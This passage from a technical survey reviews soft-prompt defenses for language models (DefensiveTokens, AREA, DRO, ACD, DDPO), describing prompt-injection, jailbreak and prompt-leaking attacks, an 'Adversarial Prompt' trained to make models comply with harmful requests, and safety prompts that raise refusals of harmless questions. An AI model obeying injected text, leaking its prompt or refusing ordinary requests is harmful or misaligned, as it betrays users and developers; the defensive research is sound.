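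| Falcon3-7B | 84.6% / 30.7 | 70.2% / 29.4 | 4.8% / 29.2 | 0.5% / 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.3% / 32.7 | 38.9% / 33.7 | 1.0% / 34.2 | 2.9% / 31.9 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, one vector cut the number of successful attacks from 144 to 1. On Falcon3-7B, one vector left 146 successes out of 208, and five left 10. The two models are similar in size, so size doesn't explain the difference. Five vectors happened to work on the four models tested, so a provider has to run this test on its own model.

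Chen and colleagues conclude that more vectors improve security but reduce usefulness. The Falcon3 results fit this well, but those for the other two models fit less well. On Llama-3.1-8B, 20 vectors gave the best win rate of the three lengths, and on Qwen2.5-7B they let through slightly more attacks than five did. The 20-vector runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, so the last column differs from the others in both vector count and learning rate.

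With five vectors, Qwen's win rate is 1.5 points higher than the undefended model's. This gain is probably noise, since the vectors learn to reproduce the undefended model's answers and have no obvious way to improve on them. If so, the 0.6-point drop on Llama-3.1-8B is also too small to interpret. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) lists that result in a table of published injection defenses and advises comparing only the before and after figures within each row, because the models, attacks and judges differ between rows.

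### Starting point, position, loss and learning rate

The remaining tests used only Llama-3.1-8B. Without vectors, attacks on the model succeed 69.2% of the time and its win rate is 29.1. The default settings are random initialization, vectors at the front, the StruQ loss and a learning rate of 0.1 (1.0 for 20 vectors).

| Change from the default | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
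| None | 0.5% / 28.4 | 0.5% / 28.5 | 0% / 29.0 |
| Start from the embedding of a space | 7.7% / 27.5 | 2.4% / 27.0 | 0% / 25.9 |
| Start from a written instruction | | | 0% / 25.7 |
| Vectors at the end of the input | 0% / 10.7 | 0% / 5.1 | 0% / 14.6 |
| SecAlign loss | 0% / 18.7 | 0% / 26.8 | 0% / 19.6 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 71.6% / 29.1 | 23.6% / 29.2 | 22.6% / 28.7 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 0.5% / 28.4 | 0.5% / 28.5 | 7.7% / 28.8 |
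| Learning rate 1.0 | 11.1% / 28.2 | 3.4% / 27.2 | 0% / 29.0 |

With 20 vectors, starting from existing embeddings blocked as many attacks as starting from random values, but the win rate was about three points lower. Lester and colleagues had found that starting from text worked best for ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their goal is harder than a single task and needs more room to search.

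When the vectors were placed at the end of the input, no attack succeeded, but the model became nearly useless, with a win rate as low as 5. The benchmark counts an attack as successful when the response begins with "hacked". A model that produces very poor text will rarely begin that way, so the 0% attack success rate is not evidence of security.

Only vectors at the front can change how the model processes the planted instruction, because the tokens that follow attend to them. Chen and colleagues reverse this when they explain the advantage of the front position, saying that the vectors can attend to all the tokens that follow.

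This experiment also bears on whether token position explains why RPO reduces ordinary ability more than PAT does. Here the loss and the data stay the same and only the position changes, and vectors placed at the front score 14 to 23 points higher. The comparison involves large trained vectors and a different kind of attack, so it doesn't settle the question for RPO, but it makes position a more likely explanation.

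**Loss.** SecAlign is a stricter way to train against injection. As well as rewarding the response to the user's instruction, it penalizes the response to the planted one. Losses of this kind usually take the form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Let $y_u$ be the response to the user, $y_p$ the response to the planted instruction, and $r(y)$ the logarithm of how much more likely training has made a response $y$. Then

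$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_u) - r(y_p)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant.

With this loss, the attack success rate fell from 0.5% to 0%, a difference of one case. The win rate dropped by 2 points with five vectors and by 9 to 10 points with one or 20. Chen and colleagues infer that a few embeddings are not enough to learn the harder objective. That would explain the result for one vector but not why 20 vectors did much worse than five, although the higher learning rate may have contributed.

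Part of the reason may be that DPO compares the two responses only with each other, so its loss can fall while the good response becomes less likely. Before training, both values of $r$ are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Take $\beta = 0.5$. If training leaves the good response alone and makes the bad one 55 times less likely, the loss falls to 0.13. If training makes the good response 55 times less likely and the bad one about 9 million times less likely, the loss falls to 0.002, even though this outcome damages the model. Vectors that affect everything after them may reach this outcome more easily than a change to the weights, since weight-level training with the SecAlign loss kept the win rate at 27.5.

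These tests used only hand-written injections, against which the StruQ loss was already nearly perfect. They did not measure whether the stricter loss would have made the vectors more resistant to optimized attack strings, where there was room to improve.

With a learning rate of 0.01, a single vector gave no protection, and a rate of 1.0 gave erratic results with one or five vectors. The best rate also depends on the number of vectors. Chen and colleagues compared these settings on AlpacaFarm, one of their main benchmarks, so their results there may look slightly better than they would on fresh data. They did not use the larger benchmarks in the ablations.

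### How much the result varies between training runs

Chen and colleagues trained five separate sets of five vectors for Llama-3.1-8B to measure the effect of chance. They tested each set on SEP, a benchmark with 9,100 injection cases on which attacks against the undefended model succeed 71.4% of the time. With the vectors, the attack success rates were 1.47%, 4.22%, 1.77%, 3.79% and 2.59%. They report an average of 2.81%, though the listed values average 2.77%. The win rate, measured on SEP against a different reference model, varied little, with an average of 53.8 and a standard deviation of 0.56.

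They call this reliable, which is fair compared with 71.4%. But the worst set let through almost three times as many attacks as the best, and the test is too large for sampling error to explain much of that difference. The likely causes are the random starting values and the order of the training examples. A gap of a point or two on SEP between this method and another therefore means little when each was trained only once. In practice, a provider could train several sets, test them on held-out attacks and release the best.

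### Why the vectors are so large

Chen and colleagues attribute the vectors' large advantage over written instructions to the large continuous space that training can search. As evidence, they compare the trained vectors with ordinary embeddings in Llama-3.1-8B by 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's 4,096 numbers. The average is 34 for vocabulary tokens (47 at most) and 4,332 for the trained vectors (4,594 at most). They conclude from this gap that it is almost impossible to find vocabulary tokens that would defend as well.

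Most of the gap was there before training began. The method draws each of the 4,096 starting values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected absolute value of such a number is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$, so the expected 1-norm of a starting vector is

$$4096 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 3270$$

The standard deviation of this sum is only about 39, so nearly every starting vector has a 1-norm between 3,150 and 3,390. The average starting vector is already about 96 times as large as the average vocabulary embedding. Training raised the average 1-norm by about 1,060, or roughly a third, so about three quarters of the final size comes from the choice of starting distribution.

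Training still moved the vectors a long way. A vector whose 1-norm rises by 1,060 must have moved at least that far, which is 31 times the 1-norm of an average vocabulary embedding. So the trained vectors differ from random noise by much more than vocabulary embeddings typically differ from one another. They may not have needed to move so far, because a high learning rate would also take them far from where they started.

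This weakens the argument about the vocabulary. No written prefix can reproduce these particular vectors, but the size of one solution, found from a very large starting point, is little evidence of whether smaller solutions exist. In the ablation, 20 vectors that started from ordinary embeddings also brought the attack success rate to 0%, although they may have grown large during training. Chen and colleagues tested a written prefix that an automated method produced by having a language model propose revisions, and it mostly failed. They did not try a gradient-guided token search like PAT's, which would have been a stronger test of what ordinary tokens can do.

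Their explanation for the success of the random start is better supported. They suggest that large starting vectors make the search easier because small ones must first grow. The calculation is consistent with this, since randomly started vectors are large from the beginning. Their size may also help explain why a learning rate of 0.01 did so little, since small steps hardly change such large vectors.

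The trained vectors' size could plausibly help because each layer adds its output to the existing activations, and an addition of ordinary size barely alters a vector a hundred times larger. The vectors may therefore pass through many layers almost unchanged and give the text nearly the same signal at each one. Their size alone doesn't get them more attention, because Llama models rescale the activations at each position to a standard size before every attention step.

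None of the ablations tests this. The comparison of starting points doesn't distinguish the effect of randomness from the effect of size, because the random vectors were also larger than the text embeddings. Two more runs would separate these effects, one starting from random vectors as small as ordinary embeddings and the other from text embeddings multiplied by about 100.

### The same recipe in a deliberation system

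*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, applies DefensiveTokens to a task very different from Chen and colleagues' benchmarks. A language model reads short opinions from about five people on a policy question and writes a consensus statement. One participant is the attacker and submits a text meant to steer the statement. Some of these texts are commands to ignore the other opinions, and others contain invented poll results or fake expert endorsements.

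The author first trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO to prefer consensus statements written without an attack, then froze the model and trained 20 vectors placed in front of the input. The vectors started from random values and were trained with the StruQ recipe on 25,000 examples, half of them clean. The optimizer was plain gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.7, close to the 1.0 that Chen and colleagues used for 20 vectors. At 32 examples per update, the run comes to about 780 updates.

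Without a defense, the planted text changed the stance of the consensus statement (agree, disagree or ambiguous) from what the model wrote without it in 57.9% of cases. With DPO plus either DefensiveTokens or SecAlign++, a newer version of SecAlign, it did so in 46% to 47%. Because the DefensiveTokens result combines DPO and the vectors, it doesn't measure how much the vectors added.

That result may understate how well the method blocks attacks. It cut attack success from 69.2% to 0.5% on the same base model, and the thesis's result for a simple filter suggests that stance changes can have other causes. A separate detector flagged more than 99% of the planted texts and replaced them with a note that the opinion had been deleted, yet the stance still changed in 47.7% of cases. With so few planted texts left, these changes can hardly come from the model obeying them. They probably come from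 the loss of one participant's real opinion, which the planted text had replaced, and from the model's poor grasp of what the majority thinks. With the detector and a structured summary of each opinion in place, training the model to count the opinions before writing lowered the figure to 20.2%.

So a defense that made the model ignore every planted text might still score about 47% here, and the vectors may have achieved nearly all the improvement possible on this measure. The experiment can't confirm this, but it does show that resisting injection solved only a small part of this system's problem.

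### Separate vectors for separate threats

DefensiveTokens cover one threat, and Chen and colleagues state that they do not apply to jailbreaks or the extraction of private data. In 2024, *Soft Begging* had proposed training a different soft prompt for each kind of attack. The name refers to the common practice of "begging" a model, in written instructions, to ignore anything harmful that follows.

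In the basic version of this training, each example has four parts: a clean prompt, a corrupted version of it, and the model's output for each. The soft prompt is trained so that the model gives the clean output when it receives the corrupted prompt. This could defend against both main threats, since the clean output is an answer to the user's question in the case of an injection, and the model's refusal of the plain request in the case of a jailbreak.

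The proposal goes further than DefensiveTokens. A developer could merge several soft prompts into one, or put a filter in front of the model that identifies the type of threat and selects the matching soft prompt. The filter would only have to recognize the type of threat, not find the malicious passage.

*Soft Begging* is a short abstract with no experiments. It describes the method and says an evaluation should measure performance on clean inputs and robustness to corrupted ones. Its claims that the soft prompts would be effective and could be combined are conjectures. DefensiveTokens later supplied evidence for the basic idea, with the important addition of clean examples, which make up half of its training data. The basic version of *Soft Begging* trains only on corrupted prompts, so nothing in it protects ordinary answers.

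The modular part is harder to support. Soft prompts trained separately have not been trained to work together, and each changes how the model processes everything after it, including any later soft prompt. A filter would add its own errors, and an attack that combines a jailbreak with an injection might not fit any category. Neither DefensiveTokens nor the thesis tests such a combination.

At least one recent soft prompt was built for a single, different threat: prompt leaking, in which a user gets an application to reveal its system prompt. The system prompt may contain the developer's business logic or even passwords for other services. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms. On each platform, between 81% and 93.5% of the applications leaked.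 About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction that forbade disclosure.

To find out why such instructions fail, they looked at attention in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In successful attacks, the response attended mostly to the attacker's query and hardly at all to the defensive instruction, from the first word onward. In failed attacks, attention was more evenly balanced. This is a correlation, so the attention pattern could as easily result from the model's compliance as cause it. Their defense, Attention Re-Anchoring (AREA), tries to reverse the pattern. It keeps the system prompt and the defensive instruction as text and inserts eight trained vectors between the instruction and the user's query.

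The defensive instruction includes a fixed refusal phrase, and training combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = -\log \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{user}}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\log p(\text{phrase} \mid \text{attack}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{use}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{defended}}\big)$$

Here $A_{\text{def}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ are the first output token's average attention per token to the defensive instruction and to the user's query, respectively. The KL divergence measures how much the defended model's word probabilities differ from the original model's. The three loss weights are 1, 0.5 and 1.

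The attention loss uses only harmless queries, so that the vectors learn a general habit rather than fit particular attacks. On its own, this loss would teach the model to pay less attention to ordinary questions, so the third loss is needed to counteract this. The third loss plays the same role as the self-written answers in DefensiveTokens, but it compares the full probabilities at every step, which carry more information than one sampled answer.

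As in DefensiveTokens, no inner attack runs during training. The training data are 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, and only 20 attack queries, which GPT-4 wrote. The test used 50 system prompts and 200 attack queries per model, including strings that an earlier attack optimized on undefended systems. GPT-4.1 rated how much of the system prompt each response revealed, from 1 (nothing) to 10, and how useful the responses to ordinary queries were, also up to 10. Each cell gives leakage, where lower is better, and then usefulness.

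| Defense | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive instruction only | 4.73 / 7.29 | 6.14 / 7.64 | 5.76 / 6.64 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 / 4.34 | 1.12 / 5.34 | not applicable |
| SysVec | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.95 / 4.13 |
| AREA | 1.57 / 6.53 | 1.40 / 7.13 | 2.06 / 6.27 |

PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the entire written system prompt with trained vectors, which leaves little to leak but loses much of what the prompt told the model to do. AREA leaks slightly more but stays far more useful. A developer whose prompt contains secrets might still prefer the other two, though it would be better to keep secrets out of the prompt.

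Yang and colleagues also tested models of up to about 70 billion parameters, much larger than those usually used to test these defenses. AREA still had the best balance of secrecy and usefulness, and its usefulness improved on the larger models. Its drawback is that each system prompt needs its own soft prompt.

In a test relevant to the question of vector size, they built three agents on one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The software accepted only text, so they had to convert the trained vectors into ordinary tokens. The agents still leaked much less than undefended ones and worked about as well, even in long conversations. For this threat, a defense can apparently still work after the kind of conversion that Chen and colleagues thought almost impossible for theirs. But the undefended agents also lacked the written instruction that AREA keeps in the prompt, so some of the benefit may have come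 from that instruction.

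## Shifting the model's internal representation of a request

PAT, RPO and DefensiveTokens all train by making chosen responses more likely. Zheng and colleagues' Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) needs no target responses. It trains a soft prompt to move the model's internal activations in a direction they found by studying how ordinary written safety prompts work.

### What a safety prompt changes inside the model

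Zheng and colleagues considered whether a safety prompt helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or whether the model can already tell them apart and the prompt only makes refusal more likely.

The researchers gave eight 7-billion-parameter models the 200 paired questions, both without a safety prompt and with each of three hand-written ones. For every input, they recorded the top layer's activations at the last input token, which the model uses to predict the first token of its response. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each list of thousands of numbers to two that keep as much of the variation between inputs as possible.

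Even without a safety prompt, a straight line largely separated the harmful questions from the harmless ones. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions and did not noticeably widen the gap between them. The movement usually had a component along the refusal direction, in which the model's sampled responses become more likely to be refusals. This supports the second explanation, although the two-dimensional picture captures only about 55% of the variation for Llama-2-chat and 23% for CodeLlama.

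If the prompt pushes the model toward refusal whether or not a request is harmful, that would explain why Llama-2-chat refused more harmless questions with Meta's default prompt. The share of harmless questions refused at least once in 20 sampled responses rose from 4% to 21%. The share of individual responses that were refusals rose from 2.7% to 5.6% (54 to 112 out of 2,000), so someone who asks once would notice a smaller effect. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) found the same side effect on Gemma 3 1B, a newer 1-billion-parameter Google model. A one-sentence safety instruction cut the share of harmful requests it answered from 26.5% to 13.8% and raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 11.6% to 19.6%.

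### Harmfulness and refusal in different places

Chat models place a few fixed marker tokens after the user's message, and Zheng and colleagues read the activations at the last of these. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, also read them at the last token of the message itself, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They examined harmful requests the models had answered and harmless ones the models had refused. At the last token of the message, the activations for these requests resembled those for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the last marker token, they resembled those for other requests that got the same kind of response, an answer or a refusal.

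Zhao and colleagues then extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal and tested whether their effects differed. They appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

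The boundary that Zheng and colleagues found between harmful and harmless questions probably reflects the coming refusal as well as harmfulness. It can't reflect refusal alone, because several of their models showed the separation even though they answered many of the harmful questions. A more encouraging result for DRO is that a detector Zhao and colleagues built on the harmfulness signal correctly classified between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused, depending on the model. The information needed to avoid these refusals was already in the models' representations, so a defense only has to make refusal depend on it.

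### How DRO finds the direction and trains the prompt

DRO has a preparation phase and a training phase.

1. The developer runs 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions through the model, without a safety prompt and with each of the three written ones. Each run gives an activation vector $x$ and the share of 20 sampled responses that were refusals.
2. PCA reduces each vector to four numbers, $g(x) = V^\top(x - a)$, where $a$ is the vector used for centering and the columns of $V$ are the first four principal components.
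3. A logistic regression learns to predict the refusal share from these four numbers. Its raw score, or logit, is $f_r(x) = w_r^\top g(x) + b_r$, and $w_r$ is the refusal direction.
4. A second logistic regression, $f_h$, learns to predict from the same four numbers whether the question was harmful.
5. Training starts from the embeddings of one written safety prompt and adjusts them by gradient descent.

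Let $x_0$ be the activations for a question behind the original written prompt, and $x_\theta$ those for the same question behind the trained one. The main loss depends only on the change in the refusal logit, $\Delta = f_r(x_\theta) - f_r(x_0)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\,l\,\ln\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-l)\,\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

The label $l$ is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

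Before training, $\Delta$ is 0 and every question has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If training raises a question's refusal logit by 2, the loss falls to $-\ln\sigma(2) \approx 0.13$ for a harmful question and rises to $-\ln(1-\sigma(2)) \approx 2.13$ for a harmless one. This shift multiplies the estimated odds of refusal by about 7.4, so an estimated 20% chance of refusal would rise to about 65%.

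A prompt that raised the scores of harmful and harmless questions alike by 2 would have an average loss of 1.13, which is worse than doing nothing. With equal numbers of each, no uniform shift lowers the average, so the prompt can improve only by treating the two kinds differently, which written safety prompts did not do. PAT's loss also balances refusals against ordinary answers, but it scores whole responses, while DRO supervises only the activations that produce the first token.

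The harmfulness loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ has the same form, with $f_h$ in place of $f_r$. It trains the prompt to keep harmful and harmless questions separate in the model's internal representation.

Both losses depend on four numbers out of the 4,096 in a typical 7-billion-parameter model's activation vector. Training could therefore scramble the other dimensions, which carry most of what the model needs to write a sensible answer, without any penalty. Zheng and colleagues complete the four principal components to a full set of perpendicular directions and collect the remaining ones in a matrix $U$. The total change then splits into two parts:

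$$\|x_\theta - x_0\|^2 = \|V^\top(x_\theta - x_0)\|^2 + \|U^\top(x_\theta - x_0)\|^2$$

The first part is the movement DRO wants. The regularizer $\mathcal{L}_U$ penalizes the second part, divided by the number of dimensions $n$, and the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_h + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_U, \qquad \beta = 0.001$$

Training takes 160 steps on the same 200 questions.

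### Results on direct requests

Zheng and colleagues tested the trained prompts on 100 requests from AdvBench and 100 from MaliciousInstruct, which covers ten kinds of harmful intent. The requests in both sets are worded differently from the "How to" questions used in training. AlpacaEval measures general usefulness as the share of responses that a judge model rates above those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives averages over the eight models, before and after DRO.

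| Starting prompt | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 49.4% | 46.9% | 65.9 |
| Meta's Llama-2 prompt | 10.3% → 1.4% | 9.8% → 1.6% | 62.5 → 63.5 |
| Mistral's prompt | 13.5% → 2.1% | 11.5% → 1.4% | 63.0 → 61.8 |
| Shortened Llama-2 prompt | 19.1% → 2.5% | 18.3% → 2.3% | 62.6 → 59.6 |

Most of the headline result comes from one model, Mistral-instruct-v0.1, which answered 62 of the 100 AdvBench requests with Meta's prompt and only 6 after DRO. The other seven models answered 2.9% of requests on average before DRO and 0.7% after, so the written prompt had left little to improve. The claim that DRO preserves general ability holds for Meta's prompt but less well for the short one, where the win rate fell by three points.

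Llama-2-chat refused all the AdvBench requests even without a safety prompt, so DRO's benefit for this model was in usefulness. The model refused 19 of 100 new harmless questions with Meta's prompt, 5 after DRO, and 1 with no safety prompt. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 47 with Meta's prompt, 54 after DRO, and 66 with no safety prompt. For direct requests, a developer using this model would have done better without a safety prompt. The new harmless questions came from the same generation process as the training questions, which makes them an easy test of false refusals.

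As a baseline, Zheng and colleagues trained soft prompts on the same 200 questions with ordinary prompt tuning, using the model's own sampled responses as good and bad examples. These prompts let through 6.8% of AdvBench requests and lowered the win rate to 56.3. DRO seems to make better use of such a small training set. The comparison doesn't cover methods like DefensiveTokens, which train on far more data.

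The ablations support the refusal loss and the regularizer more clearly than the harmfulness loss. Without the refusal loss $\mathcal{L}_r$, the models answered 10.0% of AdvBench requests, almost as many as before training. Without the regularizer $\mathcal{L}_U$, they answered slightly fewer than with the full method, but the average win rate dropped from 63.5 to 52.6, and the win rate on Mistral-instruct-v0.1 dropped from 60 to 34. Removing the harmfulness loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ made no consistent difference with Meta's prompt, but raised AdvBench compliance from 2.5% to 6.1% with the short prompt. If the position DRO reads mostly encodes refusal, some overlap between the harmfulness and refusal losses is expected, because both regressions then pick up much of the same signal.

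The questions and prompts used in preparation also affect the results. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the 100 harmful questions with AdvBench requests, compliance on MaliciousInstruct stayed at 1.6%, but the win rate fell to 59.0. Because AdvBench uses commands and the harmless set uses questions, the principal components probably captured the difference in format. Preparing with one written prompt instead of three raised compliance for the short prompt from 2.3% to 4.1%.

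The trained vectors stayed close to where they started. For 18 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt, the nearest vocabulary tokens were exactly those of the original prompt. The average Euclidean distance moved per token was between 0.38 and 0.90, which for a vector of 4,096 numbers is at most 58 in the 1-norm. The vectors of DefensiveTokens moved by at least 1,060 in the same norm. Steering refusal therefore does not require large vectors, though DRO has the advantage of starting from a text that already works. Because the vectors moved so little, rounding them back to text would usually return the original prompt and lose the improvement.

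### Training without an attacker

DRO's loss averages over plainly worded questions, and its training never searches for the most damaging input. DRO is therefore not adversarial training in Mądry and colleagues' sense of the term, and its results on direct requests are not evidence of robustness to jailbreaks.

Zheng and colleagues ran one jailbreak test, using GCG attack strings optimized on Llama-2-chat against all eight models. The average attack success rate was 54.1% without a safety prompt, 13.3% with Meta's prompt and 3.1% with DRO. But the attack was weak. Without a safety prompt, the models answered 49.4% of AdvBench requests when asked directly, so the strings added less than five percentage points. The test therefore mostly repeats the earlier measurement. With DRO, Mistral-instruct-v0.1 answered 6% of requests without the strings and 12% with them, which suggests that it was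 still somewhat vulnerable even to strings optimized on another model. The wider range of attacks in Mo and colleagues' comparison succeeded more often against DRO.

DRO may still help a little against attacks it was not trained on. It raises the refusal logit of harmful requests, so an attack must lower that logit further to succeed, though the loss sets no limit on how far an attack can lower it. Zhao and colleagues found that attack strings and role-play templates often lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high, so these attacks reduce the same quantity that DRO raises.

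Zhao and colleagues found that some persuasive rewordings make the model represent a harmful request as harmless. DRO trains the prompt to move requests that look harmless away from refusal, so these attacks might succeed more easily than they would with the original written prompt. These experiments didn't test this, but Zheng and colleagues list persuasive rewordings among the open problems and warn that safety prompts are far from sufficient without continual safety training of the model itself.

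### A re-run on a newer model

Dherin and colleagues re-ran DRO on Gemma 3 1B to compare it with their own method. They expanded JailbreakBench to 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and split them into 100 pairs each for training, selection and testing. They multiplied the harmless half of the loss by a weight $\rho$ to vary the balance between safety and false refusals. The loss they give leaves out $\mathcal{L}_h$, so their version is similar to DRO but not identical.

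| Condition on Gemma 3 1B | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instruction | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| Written instruction | 13.8% | 19.6% |
| DRO, $\rho = 0$ | 0.2% | 61.5% |
| DRO, $\rho = 5$ | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| DRO, $\rho = 75$ | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| DRO, $\rho = 500$ | 21.9% | 11.9% |
| Best soft prompt from their own method | 10.0% | 15.6% |

With the harmless term switched off, DRO simply learned to refuse. With $\rho = 5$, it beat the written instruction and the bare model on both measures. The DRO rows are somewhat inflated because each one is for the checkpoint that did best on the test requests. Of 137 checkpoints that improved both measures on the selection requests, only 88 still did so on the test requests.

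Their own method also trains the embeddings of the instruction, but it needs no fitted classifier. It compares the activations inside the model with the instruction, $A_{\text{safe}}$, and without it, $A_{\text{clean}}$, through the ratio

$$\lambda = \frac{\langle A_{\text{safe}}, A_{\text{clean}}\rangle}{\|A_{\text{clean}}\|^2}$$

Training makes $\lambda$ large for harmful requests and keeps it near 1 for harmless ones, where 1 means that the instruction has almost no effect. If this worked perfectly, the model would treat harmless requests as it does without an instruction, and Gemma would still refuse 11.6% of them. DRO pushes harmless requests away from refusal, which may be why it produced the larger gains. At $\rho = 20$, it reduced the refusal rate to 7.8%.

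Dherin and colleagues argue that their method is more reliable because 10 of its 11 improving checkpoints held up on the test requests. But the 11 checkpoints came from only five training runs, and a single run produced five of them, so the evidence for reliability is weak.

### Subtracting an opposite prompt

DRO uses one soft prompt to push the model toward refusal or away from it, depending on the request. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (ACD), by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024; a different group from the one that studied harmfulness and refusal), trains two soft prompts and combines their effects while the model writes. The Safeguarding Prompt makes the model refuse harmful requests, and the Adversarial Prompt makes it comply with them.

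1. ChatGPT writes 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions. A version of Llama-2 without safety training answers each one three times, under a safe system prompt, a reversed prompt that tells it to be harmful, and none. ChatGPT then labels each of the 600 responses as a refusal or an acceptance.
2. The two soft prompts start from the embeddings of the safe and the reversed text.
3. Training the Safeguarding Prompt raises the probability of refusals of unsafe instructions, lowers the probability of acceptances, and keeps the responses to safe instructions likely. The Adversarial Prompt swaps the first two goals and keeps the third.
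4. At run time the model processes the user's message twice, once behind each prompt, and combines the two sets of scores for the next token:

$$\text{logit} = \text{logit}_S - \alpha\,\text{logit}_A, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

In an invented example, a model responding to a harmful request must choose between a token that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. With the Safeguarding Prompt, the scores are 4.0 for refusing and 4.4 for complying, so the model would narrowly comply if only this prompt were used. With the Adversarial Prompt, the scores are 1.0 and 6.0. Subtracting half of the second set from the first gives 3.5 for refusing and 1.4 for complying, so the model refuses. For a harmless request, both prompts should give similar scores, so subtracting half of the second set leaves their order unchanged. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the scores would almost cancel and small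 differences would decide the output, which fits the finding that safety first rises with $\alpha$ and then falls.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on five sets of 100 harmful requests, and ChatGPT judged each response. On average, 71.4% of responses were harmless with the written safe prompt and 92.4% with ACD. An earlier form of contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores the model gives without any system prompt, reached 85.4%. As with DRO, models with little safety training gained most. Llama-2 without safety training rose from 50.4% to 92.2%, while Vicuna-13B rose from 92.2% to 97.2%, slightly below the earlier method's 97.6%.

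The Adversarial Prompt helps some models more than others. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2 without safety training on HarmfulQA, one of the five sets. When they subtracted the model's scores without a system prompt from its scores with the Safeguarding Prompt, 68% of its responses were harmless. When they subtracted its scores with the Adversarial Prompt instead, 95% were harmless. For a similar version of Llama-3, the figures were 98% and 100%. Subtracting the Adversarial Prompt scores from those of a model with no protective prompt left the model unsafe, with 10% to 23% harmless responses across the sets tested.

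ACD had little effect on average on three models' performance on ordinary tasks, though Guanaco-7B's win rate against the older OpenAI model fell from 92% to 85%. These tests had 100 instructions each and didn't measure refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the side effect DRO was designed to reduce.

Zhao and colleagues tested ACD on Mistral-7B-Instruct against two fixed jailbreaks and no optimized attacks. The share of harmless responses rose from 21% to 75% for the Machiavelli role-play and from 44% to 96% for a prompt that forbids apologies and words such as "cannot". They describe the Adversarial Prompt as a jailbreak made of embeddings, which makes ACD look closer to adversarial training than it is. They train the two prompts separately, so the Safeguarding Prompt never learns to resist the Adversarial one.

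Zheng and colleagues raised the possibility that someone could misuse DRO by flipping the labels in its loss to train a prompt that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They argued that this would conflict with the model's own recognition of harm and damage its general ability enough to hinder misuse. The Adversarial Prompt does much the same thing through a different loss, and it drew out more harmful responses than the hand-written reversed prompt. Zhao and colleagues report general ability only for the two prompts combined, so it is unknown how much the Adversarial Prompt alone damages the model.

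Training the pair of soft prompts takes under three minutes per model on one GPU, but using them adds computation to every response. A single soft prompt adds a fixed number of rows to the input, whereas ACD needs two sets of scores for every token the model generates. A 500-token answer requires about 1,000 token computations, and the server has to keep two sets of intermediate results in memory. The developer also needs access to the model's embeddings and to its scores for every token in the vocabulary at each step.

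## Vectors computed for each input

Every defense described so far adds the same tokens or vectors to the input, whatever the user types. The prefix can still affect requests differently because the model processes it together with the text, and DRO's training relies on this. But the same prefix has to work for every request. Obidov and colleagues give the example of a student who "bombed" a test and wants help writing an apology to a professor. A prefix strong enough to make a weakly trained model refuse a disguised request for a real bomb may make it refuse the student too.

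The alternative is to train a small network, with weights $\varphi$, that computes the vectors from the request $x$. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the training loss,

$$\min_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(P_\varphi(x),\, x)\big]\ \le\ \min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(P,\, x)\big]$$

as long as the network is also able to output the same vectors for every request. In principle, then, an input-dependent defense can fit its training data at least as well as a fixed one. As with soft prompts and text prefixes, a closer fit need not help against new attacks. The design also creates a new weakness, because an attacker who chooses $x$ now has some influence over the defense.

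### One vector from the model's own activations

Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO) gets its information about the request from the frozen model. Obidov and colleagues reject having a second language model write a custom prefix for each request, on the grounds that a small model would misjudge subtle requests and a large one would slow every response.

The developer first has to choose a layer. They run harmful and harmless requests through the model and record the activations $h_l$ at the last token of each request, at every layer $l$. The chosen layer is the one where the two groups are least alike on average:

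$$N = \arg\min_{l}\ \mathbb{E}_{u \in \text{harmful},\ v \in \text{harmless}}\big[\cos\big(h_l(u),\, h_l(v)\big)\big]$$

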